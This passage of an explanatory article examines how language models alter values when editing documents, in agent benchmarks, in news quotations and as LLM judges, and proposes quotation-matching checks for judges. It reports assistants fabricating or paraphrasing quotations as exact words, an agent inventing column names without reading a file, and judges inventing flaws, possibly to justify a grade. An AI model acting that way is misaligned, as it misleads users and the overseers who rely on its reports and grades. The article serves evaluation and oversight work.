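- *deletion = 1 − coverage*
- *corruption = coverage − score*

The score runs from 0 to 1. If a model returns a 100-entry ledger with only 95 entries and scores 0.80, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for 0.15. Deletion caused 70–73% of the damage in the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A document edited by a stronger model may therefore have the right length but contain wrong values. The calculation can understate deletion, because a model that drops five entries and invents five others still returns 100.

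A second model can miss the damage even when given both versions. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely restored documents matched the originals in meaning. Its ratings correlated at 0.63 with the program's scores, but at only 0.47 when the two versions were similar in length. It tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the original.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, the models' final scores fell by 3 to 9 points. Such tools could protect the unchanged parts of a file, because a program can replace one passage and leave the rest alone, but the models often wrote the files out themselves, as GPT-5.4 did in about half of its edits. Many of the tasks also required restructuring the whole document, which is hard to do by replacing a few passages.

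### A correct value that changes later

In another simulation, *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents, which are models that act through software tools. The agents worked with imitation email, calendar, database and online-shop services. In one task, an agent had to find final exam dates in course announcements and emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. A program checked whether the final result was correct.

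Zeng and colleagues varied the amount of material from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens while keeping the task the same. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%. Misreading can't explain all of this decline, because Claude's context window held only 200,000 tokens and, with the most material, the software had to cut some of what the agent had already collected.

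In one run, an agent correctly identified a machine's vibration reading as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. A restatement test at the first point would have shown that the agent had read the value correctly. The later mistake may have been a perception error, if the agent looked the value up again and took a different reading, or an output error, if it had the right value but wrote the wrong one. To help tell which, a tester could search the tool outputs for 2.46. If that was the reading for a neighbouring machine or time, a faulty lookup would be more likely. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often values changed like this.

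Other failures did not involve altered values. One agent fetched only the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found none that met the criteria and concluded that the shop had none. Another agent, told to keep a file's column names, invented new ones without opening the file. The success rate counts all these runs as failures, whatever the cause.

Agents did better when they could write programs that processed the tools' output directly. With 128,000 tokens of material, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. A program that copies 1.61 from a database to a spreadsheet won't change it to 2.46. But the programs also fetched more pages of results and kept long outputs out of the context window, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from preventing altered values.

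### Quotations in news answers

Anyone with the source can check whether a quotation is accurate. In February 2025, the BBC published an audit in which its journalists reviewed AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the cited article.

A larger audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, followed in October 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Direct quotations appeared in 1,053 answers, and 12% of those answers had significant problems with the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

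The two audits' figures can't be compared directly, because the 13% is a share of quotations and the 12% is a share of answers, each of which may contain several quotations. The 12% also includes correct quotations attributed to the wrong person. It therefore doesn't show how many quotations were altered or invented, or whether assistants had become better at quoting. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October figures in July 2026.

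Some alterations kept most of the meaning. In an article about a strike by Birmingham refuse workers, a union leader objected to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The model had evidently processed the substance but presented a paraphrase as her exact words. The same answer contained two other quotations that the journalists could not find in any source.

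Other alterations changed the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the European Union were "not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet". In another case, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had called it "a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. The journalist who checked the answer thought these reports were probably the source of the mistake. If so, the model moved the outlets' words "trade war" inside the quotation marks.

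The auditors could compare an answer with the article it cited, but this doesn't show what text the assistant had received, since it may never have opened the article or may have taken the words from another page. In one answer, however, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also stated that he had died on April 21, 2025. This looks like an evaluation error, because Copilot had the fact that ruled out its answer.

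Newer audits don't always rely on journalists. In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers to questions about elections contained a factual error. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the company graded the answers with its own AI model. How reliable such a figure is depends on how accurately the grading model reads the answers.

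### Judges that misdescribe what they grade

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used language models to grade AI-written medical texts. They report that judges sometimes misdescribe the answer they are grading, invent flaws in it or change the task. In one study they cite, Curran and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4o-based judge on clinical trial design and found that in some matching tasks it altered the problem it was supposed to assess. In another, Vasilev and colleagues found that judges were unreliable at detecting invented facts in summaries of patient records.

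The review gives no rates for these failures, so it shows that they occur but not how common they are. A false description doesn't prove that the judge misread its input, since the judge may have invented the flaw to fit its grade, as GPT-6 Astra may have done with the slack chains.

Good agreement with experts doesn't rule this out. Judges and experts agreed a median of 83% of the time in 13 studies that reported a rate, but those studies generally compared grades or labels. Raters can agree on those without agreeing on the reasons, as in Beesetty's study.

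Altered material can also sharply reduce a model judge's agreement with human annotators. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with annotators was 0.78 for the original concepts and 0.24 for altered ones. Prior expectations may have caused the judge to misread the altered concepts, or it may have detected the changes and wrongly classified them as harmless.

Li and colleagues also describe a narrower way of judging, in which a model splits a text into single statements and checks each one against the patient's records. In one study of hospital summaries, judges agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. Because each label concerns a specific claim, mistakes are easier to trace than when the judge gives one grade for the whole text.

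### Checking quotations by string search

One safeguard is to make the judge restate the evidence for every criticism. The instruction could be:

> For each criticism, copy the exact words it refers to and give their line number. If the criticism is that something is missing, copy the words from the source that should have been covered.

A program then searches the graded text for each quotation, or the source if the criticism is about an omission. If it finds no match, it discards the criticism or has the judge try again. This catches many invented flaws, such as a criticism that an expense report lists "three beers" when those words aren't in it. The same search would catch Perplexity's altered quotation about pay cuts.

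The program has to ignore harmless differences, such as line breaks and the style of quotation marks. It should not accept near matches in general, because "$83" is a near match for "$38". However, a judge that corrects "Hliton" to "Hilton" when quoting will fail a strict search even if its criticism is sound. Translated quotations will fail too, which matters for an audit in 14 languages.

The search can't detect a flaw that the judge overlooked. If the judge skips line 23 and approves the report without criticism, there is no quotation to check. A stricter procedure requires the judge to copy every line and give a decision on each one, so a program can detect a skipped line.

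Criticisms about omissions are also hard to check. Suppose a judge says that a medical note leaves out a penicillin allergy, and quotes the patient mentioning it. The search can confirm that the patient said this, but not that the note omits it, because the note may describe the allergy in other words. The search also can't find omissions that the judge failed to report. The fact-by-fact check that Fox and colleagues tested targets omissions more directly, but it still missed most of them.

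A quotation can also be genuine without supporting the claim it is used for. ChatGPT attributed the words "balanced and fair", about a minerals deal, to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but the article it cited correctly attributed them to a minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. A string search would miss this error because the words do appear in the article. Similarly, a judge could quote "minibar, two glasses of wine, $38" correctly but cite it as evidence of a breach of the limit on taxi fares.

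Catching such errors requires a second check, in which a person or another model reads the quotation in context and decides whether it supports the criticism. The two checks together can help identify the kind of error. If the quotation isn't in the text, the judge probably misread or miscopied the passage. If it is accurate but doesn't support the criticism, an evaluation error is more likely.
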